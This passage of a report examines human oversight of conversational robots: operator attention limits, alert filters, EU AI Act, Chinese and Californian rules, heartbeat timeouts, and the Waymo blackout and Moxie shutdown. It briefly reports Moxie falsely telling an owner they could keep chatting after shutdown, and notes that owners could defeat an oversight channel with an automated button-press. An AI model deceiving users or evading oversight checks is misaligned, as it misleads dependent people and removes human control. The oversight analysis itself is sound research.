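Automatic alerts are the most obvious way to spare the operator from watching all the time, but they are less useful when faults are rare, because false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 90% of harmful replies but also flags 5% of good ones. Out of 10,000 replies, it would flag nine harmful ones and about 500 good ones, so only one alert in 57 would be real. After a morning of mostly false alarms, most people would start dismissing alerts without reading them.

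It would be better for the filter to act first. When it flags a reply, the robot can say that it isn't sure and offer to find someone, and the operator can review the case afterwards. If the alarm is false, the visitor hears one unhelpful sentence. This works only for faults that the filter can recognise, and the filter can break. Bainbridge asked who would notice if an alarm system stopped working. An owner can check the filter by sending it a known bad reply every morning, with the loudspeaker off.

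There is better evidence for shorter shifts. When Mackworth let people alternate half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, they kept up their initial performance. A desk open eight hours a day would then need two operators taking turns, or one operator and long periods without a monitor. To keep the cost down, the owner could give the resting operator other work, as long as it is a real break from watching.

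Drills give operators errors to find when real ones are rare. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short bursts of searching with many targets, and with feedback on each answer, improved people's performance when targets became rare again. Airports similarly insert fictional weapons into the X-ray images that screeners inspect. In quiet periods, an owner could play operators recorded conversations, some with a planted false answer, and tell them at once which false answers they missed. The drill should require them to press the stop button, because operators are often reluctant to interrupt even when they can see that something is wrong. The owner could also use the results to estimate how many errors the operator catches.

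Reducing the workload helps most when the operator would otherwise be doing several jobs at once. The simulator experiment suggests that an operator who also answers the telephone will miss much more than one who only monitors the robot. But Mackworth's participants had nothing else to do and still got worse at their task within an hour. The best arrangement is probably an operator with one robot, no other duties and frequent breaks, but few owners would pay for this unless the operator's mistakes were dangerous.

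### Green's objection to relying on a human monitor

Green (2022) thinks the problem goes beyond tired operators. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee software used by governments. He found that, according to most of the evidence, people are generally unable to do the checking these policies expect. He also argues that the promise of a human check makes it easier to introduce software that nobody should have accepted, and that when something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person who was supposed to be checking.

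Green wants institutions to do their checking earlier, without removing people from every decision. Before adopting software, a government agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then be able to review the case and reject it.

An operator who catches 70% of errors is much better than none if the robot would be acceptable without one. Green's argument applies to an owner who admits that the robot is too unreliable to run by itself but says that monitoring makes up for it. That owner is depending on the operator to catch nearly everything, and the experiments on attention give little reason to expect this. However, Green's examples are government decisions about people's lives, and a university needn't hold a public review before using a robot to direct people to the lifts.

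Checks on AI toys have begun to happen earlier. After the consumer group's 2026 findings, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's took down listings for the toys it had criticised. Giella (2026) reports in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* that by 3 December Amazon had removed AI chatbot toys from several makers and said that brands selling AI toys must get its approval in advance. Rachel Franz of the children's advocacy group Fairplay complained that it was unclear how Amazon would decide. To be useful, an approval test would have to run for more than 40 minutes, because the panda's safeguards took that long to fail.

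## What laws and standards require

In the European Union, whether the law requires someone to monitor a conversational robot depends mainly on what the robot is for. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk, and a robot receptionist that gives directions at a university usually isn't one. Privacy law also raises the question of whether anyone may listen to the robot's conversations at all.

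### What an overseer must be able to do

The oversight rule is Article 14. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the maker of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

1. understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with faults;
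2. remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A read-only log helps with the first three abilities but provides neither of the last two. The owner of a high-risk robot would therefore have to give the operator, or someone else following the conversation, a way to intervene.

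The fourth and fifth abilities are also harder to provide for speech than for movement. An operator can correct a spoken sentence but can't reverse it. A robot arm is usually safe when it stands still, but a robot that stops speaking after "Don't take the white tablets with" hasn't told the listener what to avoid. A stop button for speech should probably make the robot finish with a stored sentence such as "Please wait while I fetch a nurse."

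Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, which leaves room for an operator who responds to alerts instead of following every conversation. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, and the experiments on attention show that putting a person in front of a screen isn't enough to make it so. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The authority requirement is useful because operators can be reluctant to interrupt.

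### When a talking robot is high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways an AI system can be high-risk. The first is that the system is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or is itself such a product, and an independent body must assess the product before sale. The second is that the system's use is listed in Annex III of the Act.

An ordinary robot receptionist fits neither description. Giving directions isn't on the list in Annex III. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, clarifies that AI used only for user assistance or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety (text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, 2026). An owner who wants the robot to lead people out of a burning building should therefore recheck its classification.

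The same robot could greet parents at a school's door without being high-risk. If its maker intends it to grade pupils' spoken English and choose their next lesson, it falls under point 3 of Annex III, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* identifies as the list of education and training uses. Systems that do narrow procedural tasks or preparatory work can be exempt unless they profile people, and a maker who relies on an exemption must document why. A classroom robot that infers pupils' emotions from their faces or voices is banned except for medical or safety reasons.

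A care robot is high-risk if, for example, it is a medical device that needs independent assessment, or if its maker intends it to recognise emotions from faces or voices. Care work alone does not make a robot high-risk, and a robot that only keeps residents company may meet neither of these conditions.

Adding an operator doesn't change a robot's risk classification. According to Mondaq's account of the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement can't change a system's intended purpose. A maker therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules by promising that someone will watch. The draft was open for consultation until 23 July 2026, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, so details may change.

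The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 14.

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as education and emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were already in use before the rules applied | 2 August 2030 |

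Other systems already in use before the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private school that starts using an English-grading robot in November 2027 might therefore never have to comply with Article 14. However, makers often replace a robot's language model, and it is unclear how different the new model must be for the replacement to count as a significant change.

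### Telling visitors about the AI and the operator

The duty to disclose AI already applies to robot receptionists. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service under their own name, to design those systems so that people learn they are interacting with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give humanoid robots and robotic companion pets as examples. A university that builds its own robot receptionist is also a provider.

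Providers need not tell people that they are interacting with an AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. A robot's owner should be careful with this exception, because people can see that a silicone head is a machine but not whether software or a person is choosing its words.

The European Commission warns in its guidelines that a service can't avoid disclosure just because a human could intervene. Where a service mixes AI replies with human ones, people must know which replies come from the AI, unless a person acting as the main partner in the conversation has properly reviewed and sent them. An operator who approves every sentence might meet this exception, but one who steps in twice a day would not. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

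The notice must come no later than the first interaction and take account of children, older people and people with disabilities. This applies to any robot that serves the general public, even if it wasn't designed for these groups. A blind visitor can't read a sign on the desk, so the robot should also give the notice aloud.

Systems that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research are exempt from the duty. The Commission's example is an experiment on whether people can tell an AI from a human in spoken conversation, much like the concierge robot experiment. The duty applies if the same system also serves ordinary visitors.

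Article 50 doesn't require the robot to say that a person may be listening or speaking. Yet participants in the concierge experiment usually assumed they were talking to an AI, so they would be less likely to expect an operator than an AI. A robot can mention both the AI and the operator in its greeting: "I'm an AI. A member of staff can follow this conversation and may answer through me."

### When a user is in danger

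China and California have written rules for companion AI, where a user's life may be in danger. China issued its Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services on 10 April 2026, and they have been in force since 15 July. According to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, they cover services offered to the public that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. The definition in the Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft did not require the emotional interaction to be continuing.

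This change helps exclude ordinary reception robots from the Measures. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) confirms that the Measures do not cover customer service without continuing emotional interaction.

The draft explicitly required a person to take over the conversation if a user clearly spoke of suicide or self-harm, and required the company to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. A companion robot would therefore have legally needed a channel for an operator to take over, and the company would have needed someone on duty at all hours.

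Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* describes Article 13 of the final text more generally, as requiring companies to promptly identify safety risks to users and take emergency measures in response. The description doesn't mention a human takeover, but the full article may still require one. A company that wants to run a companion robot in China without operators should check the full article first.

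The Measures give extra protection to children and older people. Dong and Wang, two Chinese legal scholars, argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026) that defining vulnerable groups by age is too simple and that a person's mental condition should also count. A 55-year-old with dementia may need more protection than a healthy 80-year-old.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), known as SB 243, uses "operator" for the company that offers a chatbot, not for a person who watches conversations. Most of its duties have applied since 1 January 2026, and annual reporting begins on 1 July 2027, according to Bass, Berry & Sims. The law covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can keep up a relationship over several conversations, but it exempts customer-service bots.

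The company must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis line. It doesn't have to bring one of its own staff into the conversation. The company could therefore comply by having the robot give the crisis line's telephone number, though a distressed user would then have to make the call.

California's SB 243 requires companies to disclose that users are talking to an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human (California Legislature, *Senate Third Reading SB 243*, 2025). Companies must always tell users they know to be minors. The bill as first introduced would also have required regular independent audits and steps to avoid rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to keep them talking, but lawmakers removed both requirements. These amendments weakened outside checks on the company but didn't change the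 operator's role, because neither version required a human to take over. A further bill to amend the section containing these duties was before an Assembly committee in July 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB300*).

### Stopping the wheels and stopping the words

A robot that moves also has to meet safety rules for machines. The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. It requires machines to have a control that brings them safely to a complete stop. With some exceptions, they must also have an emergency stop.

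For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation also provides for remote supervision where relevant. The supervisor must receive a complete and accurate picture of the machine's movement and an alert when a dangerous situation calls for intervention. The supervisor can start or stop the machine or move it to a safe position, but only while able to see the area where it moves, directly or by camera. If the supervisory function isn't active, the machine must not be able to operate.

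This is the clearest case of a channel that is legally essential, but the rule concerns movement. It doesn't require constant watching, since the regulation describes the supervision as non-permanent. A wheeled receptionist might need its supervisory function on all night, even if the supervisor looks at the screen only when an alert arrives. The rule wouldn't apply to a talking head fixed to a desk.

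ISO 13482 is an international safety standard for personal care robots. Its 2014 edition covers mobile servant robots, robots that assist a person's movements and robots that carry people. It distinguishes an emergency stop from a protective stop, which halts movement in an orderly way and keeps the program's state so the robot can resume. Such standards are normally voluntary, but makers use them to show that a robot is safe. ISO 13482 deals with physical hazards and doesn't set out how a remote operator should supervise a conversation.

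An emergency stop typically cuts power to the motors and may leave the computer and loudspeaker running. A stationary robot could therefore keep telling people to use the lift during a fire, and a supervisor watching a map and a camera picture would see nothing wrong. Muting the loudspeaker wouldn't stop the wheels, so the operator needs separate controls for speech and movement, or one that stops both.

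Under the Omnibus, Article 14 of the AI Act no longer applies directly to AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a machine. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's high-risk rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A robot that grades pupils' English remains high-risk under Annex III, whether or not it counts as a machine.

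### The privacy of the person talking

The owner has more to justify when an operator can hear more. A voice or transcript that can be linked to a person is personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, so the owner needs a legal basis for letting an operator listen. The Omnibus leaves the GDPR in force.

Consent is one possible basis, but a visitor doesn't consent just by standing near a microphone. They have to know what they are agreeing to, agree by a clear action and be free to refuse. If the only way to find Dr Silva's office is to talk to a monitored robot, the choice isn't really free. A printed map or a person to telephone would help.

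A hotel could instead rely on its legitimate interests, if these outweigh the effect on guests. A public university can't use that basis for its official tasks and would need another, such as carrying out a task in the public interest. In either case, the owner has to tell people who receives their data, why, and how long it will be kept. If an outside company employs the operator, the owner has to disclose this even if visitors never notice that there is an operator.

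Rules on recording can be stricter. German criminal law makes it an offence to record, without authorisation, words that are not spoken in public. California generally requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. How far these laws protect a conversation in a crowded lobby depends on who could reasonably overhear it, so an owner needs local legal advice before switching on a recorder.

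The GDPR also requires data minimisation, which means collecting no more data than is necessary for the purpose. An operator who must intervene has good reason to hear the visitor live, because audio speeds up replies, but this doesn't justify storing the recording. Someone who reviews conversations a week later can usually work from text with the names removed.

The GDPR sets no fixed limit on keeping logs, but the owner may keep personal data no longer than necessary. For high-risk systems, Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. These logs are for tracing faults and risks and need not contain every word of a conversation. An owner could probably keep the times of takeovers, stops and system failures for six months and delete most transcripts after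 a few weeks, once people have had time to complain.

### NEO's operator by appointment

1X Technologies' home robot NEO shows a way to limit how much a remote operator sees and hears. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that the humanoid costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and can do only the most basic household tasks by itself. For other tasks, the customer schedules a session in an app, and a 1X employee in California then controls the robot and can see and hear the home through it.

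According to BGR, operators take control only on request, so the customer can put away letters or ask the children to play elsewhere before the session starts. The robot's ears light up blue while an operator has access, and the customer can end the session at any time.

The appointment covers the person who made it more fully than it covers others in the house. A visiting neighbour may not know what the robot's blue ears mean. It would be clearer to announce each session aloud at the start and to require the operator to leave if someone objects.

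1X also wants to use data from homes, with customers' permission, to make NEO more autonomous. Customers can opt out of some data collection and sharing. Under the GDPR, doing the laundry and training a future robot are separate purposes, so agreement to the first doesn't cover the second.

Appointments protect privacy because nobody watches between them. But an operator who arrives at four o'clock to fold towels won't hear a false answer the robot gave at noon, so appointments work better for help with planned tasks than for monitoring conversation.

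### The same robot in a hotel and on a dementia ward

A hotel and a care home might buy the same wheeled robot, which uses a language model and has an operator who can listen, type replies and stop it. The hotel might use it to answer questions about breakfast and taxis, while the care home might use it to keep people with dementia company.

| | Hotel lobby | Dementia ward |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight under Article 14 | Not required | Required if the robot's purpose makes it high-risk |
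| Disclosure of the AI in the EU | At the first interaction, in words that children can follow | The same, with simple reminders for people who forget |
| Legal basis for a listening operator | Perhaps legitimate interests, with a clear notice | A basis for ordinary data and an additional one for health data |
| China's Measures | Outside their scope | Covered if the service provides continuing emotional interaction |
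| California's SB 243 | Exempt if used only for customer service | Probably covered |

If the ward's robot only makes conversation, Article 14 of the AI Act may not apply, although the robot's users are much less able than hotel guests to recognise a false answer. A resident might ask when her husband is coming, and the robot might answer "soon" when he died six years ago. The Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm, and the home has its own duty of care under national law, but neither rule specifically requires an operator to monitor the conversation live.

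If the maker adds software that alerts a nurse when a resident's voice sounds distressed, the robot becomes an emotion recognition system and Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027. Some makers may leave out this safety feature to avoid the stricter duties. An alert based only on words in the transcript would probably not count as emotion recognition, because the Act's definition depends on biometric data, such as a face or voice.

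Consent is also harder in the care home. A resident may agree in the morning to an operator listening and forget by lunch, or may never have understood the question. National law determines who can decide for her. What she says about her pain or medicines is health data, which the home may be able to use to provide care if the people handling it are bound by professional secrecy. A hotel could hire a remote operator from an outside firm, but the care home would do better to put the operator's screen at the nurses' station, where whoever hears a resident in distress can go to her.

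## Whether a robot should keep working without its operator

The nurse operating the robot will sometimes be unable to monitor it, either because the screen at the nurses' station has gone blank or because the nurse is with a resident down the corridor. Somebody has to decide in advance what the robot does then, since the nurse won't be able to decide at the time.

### Four responses to a missing operator

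The robot can do one of four things.

1. Carry on unchanged. The visitor notices nothing, and neither does anyone else unless the robot also raises an alarm.
2. Enter a degraded mode. The robot keeps its safer functions, such as stored answers, and drops the rest.
3. Finish the current conversation and accept no new one. The present visitor gets an answer, and the next one finds a notice with a telephone number.
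4. Stop at once. The robot breaks off, ideally with a short sentence about where to get help.

To design a degraded mode, the builder has to know which functions need the operator. *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* (Sriganesh, Maier and colleagues, 2024) describes robots from Carnegie Mellon University that search places such as collapsed buildings, where radio links are poor. The robots have four modes, from full manual control to exploring by themselves. Software on each robot checks every request to change mode and refuses it if something the mode needs is missing. For example, the robot won't enter joystick mode if no joystick commands are arriving. Exploring doesn't require those commands, so the robot needs the operator's channel for joystick mode but not for exploring.

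A robot that loses its operator can finish its current conversation and then stop. This suits a reception desk, where a conversation lasts a minute or two, but is much less useful for a companion robot, whose conversation may go on all evening.

Even stopping at once can take preparation. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that if a remote specialist doesn't answer a truck's request for help, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. A robot on a desk doesn't have to avoid traffic, but it still needs a closing sentence that makes sense at midnight, when there may be no staff to ask for help.

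### Heartbeats and timeouts

The robot has to detect that the operator has gone before it can respond. The usual method is a heartbeat, a short message that one program sends another at regular intervals to show that it is still running. The robot restarts a timer whenever a heartbeat arrives. If the timer reaches a set limit, called the timeout, the robot treats the connection as lost. The robot has to run this timer itself because nobody can send it a stop command over a broken connection.

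A shorter timeout causes more false alarms but leaves the robot unwatched for less time after a real failure. Suppose the operator's console sends a heartbeat every second and the network loses 1% of them at random. A robot that reacted to a single missing heartbeat would raise about 36 false alarms an hour. If it waited for three missing heartbeats in a row, it would raise one about every twelve days and still detect a real failure within about four seconds. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so a timeout of 10 or 20 seconds is probably more practical for a robot receptionist. The robot should also wait until the connection has been steady for a minute or so before it reopens, because an unstable connection would otherwise make it switch repeatedly between greeting visitors and turning them away.

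A heartbeat from the operator's console is better than one from a server between the console and the robot, because the server will keep sending it after the console has crashed. But a heartbeat from the console shows only that the console is running. If an operator goes home on Friday and leaves the page open until Monday, the robot will keep receiving heartbeats all weekend with nobody at the console.

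A regular button press shows that somebody is near the console, though they can press it without looking up. Tesla's reply to Senator Markey mentions software that detects inattentive remote operators, but doesn't explain how it works. For conversations, a better check might be to ask the operator now and then what the last visitor wanted, since an operator who can't answer wasn't following the conversation.

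Each request for help also needs its own timer. An operator can be present and attentive but busy with someone else, so without a timer the robot can wait indefinitely even when its connection is working. The aquarium robots in Osaka had such a timer, and used a template to recommend a souvenir when the operator missed the deadline.

### How many hours are at stake

Suppose the robot works 99% of the time, the operator's channel works 95% of the time, and the two fail independently. If the robot needs the channel to run, it serves visitors only when both are working, or 94.05% of the time (0.99 × 0.95). If it can run without the channel, it serves them 99% of the time, but for 4.95% of the total time (0.99 × 0.05) it does so with no operator able to watch.

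At a desk that is open 2,000 hours a year, the owner can either lose 99 hours of service or accept 99 unwatched hours.

The assumption of independence makes little difference to these totals. An essential channel would give 95% service if the robot failed only while the channel was already down, and 94% if the two never failed together. The timing of the failures matters more. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that a blackout in San Francisco knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. A robot with a battery and a mobile connection might lose its operator in such an emergency, when the lobby is full of people asking where to go.

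The example also assumes that an operator is watching whenever the channel works. If a single operator takes Mackworth's half-hour rests and the robot closes during them, service falls from 94% to 47%.

The share of time the channel works may also depend on the policy, so it may not be 95% under both. If a broken channel closes the desk, visitors complain and somebody repairs the channel that morning. If the robot carries on as usual, the fault may last until someone happens to open the log. A single unnoticed fault of three weeks would bring the channel below 95% for the year.

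### A rule for choosing

The following rule is original to this report and untested. It compares the value of an hour of the robot's work with and without an operator.

Let B be the benefit of an hour of service and L the expected harm from an unwatched hour, both in the same unit. Let c be the share of that harm that an operator prevents. An unwatched hour is then worth B − L, a watched hour is worth B − L(1 − c), and an hour with the robot switched off is worth 0.

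With an essential channel, the robot runs when an operator is watching and closes when nobody is. This is the right policy if watched hours do more good than harm and unwatched hours do more harm than good:

L(1 − c) < B < L

If B is greater than L, the robot is worth running even when no one is watching it, so the channel can be optional. If B is less than L(1 − c), the robot does more harm than good even with its operator, and the owner shouldn't deploy it.

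The value of c depends on three things going right. The operator has to be attending, has to notice the error and has to act in time. Consider two invented operators. A distracted one attends half the time, notices 60% of errors when attending, and acts in time on half of those, so c = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15. A good one manages 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, which gives about 0.77. The experiments on attention suggest that the first is easier to find than the second. With L set to 1, the rule gives these answers:

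| Hourly benefit B | Distracted operator (c = 0.15) | Good operator (c = 0.77) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.23 | Don't deploy | Don't deploy |
| 0.23 to 0.85 | Don't deploy | Essential channel |
| 0.85 to 1 | Essential channel | Essential channel |
| Above 1 | Optional channel | Optional channel |

A better operator makes a robot worth running at a lower benefit, but whether it may run unwatched depends only on B and L. An owner who wants a robot to work through the night therefore has to make the robot safer rather than hire a better day operator.

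Owners can do the most damage in the case shown in the second row, which illustrates Green's objection to human oversight. Suppose B is 0.5 and the owner believes the operator is good. The owner then expects each hour to be worth 0.27. If the operator is actually the distracted one, each hour is worth −0.35, but the essential channel makes everyone feel safe.

Operators can also cause harm, and c should be net of that harm. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites a federal investigation into a Waymo robotaxi that drove past a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. On a smaller scale, an operator who types the wrong room number can cause a robot receptionist to misdirect a visitor.

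The owner can apply the rule to each function separately. Directions to the lifts probably do more good than harm with nobody watching, but answers about medicines may not. When the robot loses its operator, it should switch to a degraded mode that keeps only the functions for which B is greater than L.

### What the rule leaves out

The omission that matters most in practice is the harm done by a sudden stop. If B is 0.6 and L is 1, each unwatched hour does a net harm of 0.4. If breaking off a conversation does a harm of 0.1, stopping at once is worthwhile only when the operator will be away for more than 15 minutes. Stopping does almost no harm once the visitor has left, so it is usually better to finish the conversation and then close than to stop at once or carry on, unless the current conversation is the danger.

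A companion robot may have no natural end to wait for, and it can't predict how long the operator will be gone. With these numbers, it could continue for 15 minutes and then stop. If the operator returns sooner, it has lost nothing by waiting. Otherwise it has lost 0.2, twice what it would have lost by stopping immediately. Its loss is never more than twice the smallest loss possible if the operator's return time were known in advance.

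The rule also leaves out wages. A good operator prevents harm worth 0.77 an hour, and if the operator costs more than that, a robot that is acceptable unwatched may as well run unwatched. If a robot needs its operator, the owner has to subtract the wage from the benefit before making the comparison.

Rights are harder to include because the rule adds up everybody's gains and losses. If enough visitors each save a minute, their gains can outweigh the harm to one patient who takes the wrong tablets. Many people would say that the patient has a right that no number of saved minutes can override. Visitors also have a right to privacy, which monitoring infringes even when it prevents harm. Where a law requires an operator or forbids listening, the owner can't use the rule to decide.

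Finally, somebody has to be accountable for what the robot says. A hospital might reasonably want a named person on duty, even if that person catches few errors, so that a family with a complaint has someone to talk to.

### The best case for each side

The best argument for making the operator's channel optional is that an essential one creates a single point of failure. In the availability example, the channel fails five times as much as the robot, so requiring it would make the robot depend on something less reliable than itself. If twenty robots share one operator centre, a fault or attack there silences all twenty. This most harms people with nowhere else to turn, such as a frightened resident whose robot stops mid-sentence at three in the morning.

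If a robot can't work without its channel to the operator, its users may also have to accept being watched. The Mozilla Foundation found this with Moxie, a talking robot for children that cost about $800. Parents could withdraw their consent to the company's collection of their child's data, but they would then lose the use of the robot.

The opposing argument is that when the operator is optional, oversight can gradually disappear without anyone deciding to end it. For example, the owner might drop the evening shift because evenings are quiet, then have the operator answer the telephones as well. Later, a cable might come loose and never be plugged back in. The robot would sound the same throughout, and the owner's website would still say that a person monitors it. If the robot can't run without its connection to the operator, each of these steps closes the desk, so the owner has to notice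 and decide what to do.

With an alarm, the robot can keep working while somebody gets a message that the operator is missing, which works as long as people respond. They can ignore an alarm for weeks, whereas a closed reception desk is difficult to ignore. But an owner under enough pressure to keep the desk open can also defeat an essential channel, for instance with a small program that presses the operator's button.

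### Drones that lose their link

Designers of small drones have faced this question for years, because a drone can easily fly out of range of its pilot. Many drones and their ground stations exchange "heartbeat" messages about once a second. If these stop for several seconds, the drone does what the pilot chose before take-off, typically hovering, landing or flying back to where it started. Some autopilots can also continue a planned route.

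A drone needs its link to the pilot for some flights and not for others, and cutting the motors is hardly ever the right response to losing it. This supports the middle two responses. But the fallback can also fail. A drone that flies home in a straight line at 30 metres will hit a 40-metre crane in its path, and the pilot can no longer steer it around. Similarly, a conversational robot might switch to stored answers when its stored answer about Dr Silva's office is wrong.

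Drones are a less useful comparison for unnoticed lapses, because a drone pilot notices at once when the picture freezes, while the operator of a robot receptionist may not be looking.

### Robotaxis in a blackout

Waymo's driverless taxis provide the best-documented test. The cars drive themselves and request help from remote assistants when a situation is unclear. Waymo's February 2026 letter to Senator Markey reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. The assistants don't watch the cars continuously. According to the letter, the cars resolve the situation before anyone answers in the vast majority of cases, and a car that loses all contact can keep driving until it finds a place to pull over.

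On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asks an assistant to confirm that it may go. It then waits for an answer, according to Waymo's filing to California's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026). At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stayed stopped at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

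Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary of a later city hearing, says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure appears to be the number of stops, not cars.

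The city reported in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) that one stationary car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and others got in the way of fire crews. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, one of which lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, which stopped new rides but did not move the cars that were already stuck.

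The blackout suggests that treating an operator as either present or absent is too simple. By Waymo's description, a car that lost its connection would have looked for somewhere to pull over, but a car that was still connected waited at the junction for an answer. The cars needed a time limit on that wait. Some may also have lost their connection, since the mobile networks suffered too, but Waymo blamed the number of requests in its filing. Pulling over might not have worked everywhere. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out that a plan to pull over assumes the car can reach the side of the road without guidance, and Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stalled cars were blocking one another.

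Because of the blackout, hundreds of cars also needed help with the same question at once, and one assistant per 43 cars was too few to handle them all. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in questions about dead traffic signals, and a way to tell the cars that an area has no power so that they ask less often. The cars therefore depend less on the channel in a blackout. Zoox, which also runs robotaxis, told Senator Markey in a letter that it tracks how busy its remote assistants are and can call in more of them or offer fewer robotaxis. A firm with twenty robot receptionists could similarly close five desks when the queue for the operator gets too long.

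An advocate of essential channels could fairly reply that Waymo had a reason for the confirmations, since a wrong guess at a junction can kill someone and waiting usually doesn't. Both risks are smaller for a talking robot. A wrong answer is seldom fatal, and a robot receptionist that pauses doesn't block an ambulance, as a stopped car can. Its owner can let it wait briefly for the operator, provided it tells the visitor what it is waiting for and gives up after perhaps 20 seconds.

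### Moxie after its maker closed

Moxie's maker, Embodied, announced in December 2024 that it was closing after an investor withdrew. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that the company expected every Moxie to stop working, probably within days. The robots were about to lose the company's servers, which did their language processing, rather than an operator. But the case shows how an abrupt stop affects people who are attached to a robot, and how little protection they may have.

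Embodied's *Closing FAQs* told parents that Moxie would have no interactive functions offline, that they would get no refunds, and that the law required no particular notice. The company supplied a letter to help parents explain the shutdown to their children. Popular Science's *'I love you… goodbye'* describes videos of children crying as their parents tried to explain it. In one video, an owner asked Moxie whether to keep it on her shelf after the shutdown. Moxie said it liked the idea and falsely told her that they could then keep chatting, though the shutdown was the subject on which she most needed accurate information.

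The same FAQ said that nobody could replicate the cloud services locally, but within about two months the company had released software that let families run a replacement server at home. The dependence on the cloud had been a design decision, or at least something a small team could largely undo when it had to.

According to Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release*, families had to install a final update before the company's servers shut down, by 30 January at the latest, to keep their robots working. A family that missed the announcement was left with an $800 robot that no longer worked. The company offered no support and no guarantee that the software was secure or lawful to use. The setup instructions for OpenMoxie involve an OpenAI account, so the "local" server still seems to rely on another company's language model.

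Moxie strongly supports the worry about abandoned users raised by those who consider an operator optional, but it doesn't show that the robots should have kept talking to children with nobody responsible for them. With the home server, a parent takes over that responsibility and can read the log files, which are kept on the family's own computer. A similar arrangement would make sense for any companion robot. Before selling it, the maker could prepare a reduced version that works without the company and say plainly who would then be in charge of it.

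### Robots that talk without the cloud

A robot can now hold a conversation without the internet. *Conversational AI without the Cloud*, by Watson, Sobolewska and colleagues, describes Euclid, a humanoid at Edinburgh Napier University that runs on one laptop with an 8-gigabyte graphics chip. The laptop recognizes speech with a version of Whisper, generates replies with a compressed 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and turns them into speech. To save time, Euclid starts speaking the first sentence of a reply while the software prepares the rest.

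The team took Euclid to four public events, including a United Nations conference in Geneva and the Edinburgh Fringe, and recorded 5,161 turns of dialogue. So a local robot can cope with the public for days, though far from smoothly. When a visitor paused to think, Euclid treated the turn as over and started talking. It answered bystanders, and sometimes its own operators, as if they were the visitor. Its replies could turn into lectures, and material from one event could carry over into the next unless somebody reset it.

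These events don't show that such a robot is safe alone. Team members were nearby, and Watson and colleagues analysed the mood and topics of the conversations (79% of visitors' remarks were positive) but not whether the robot's answers were true.

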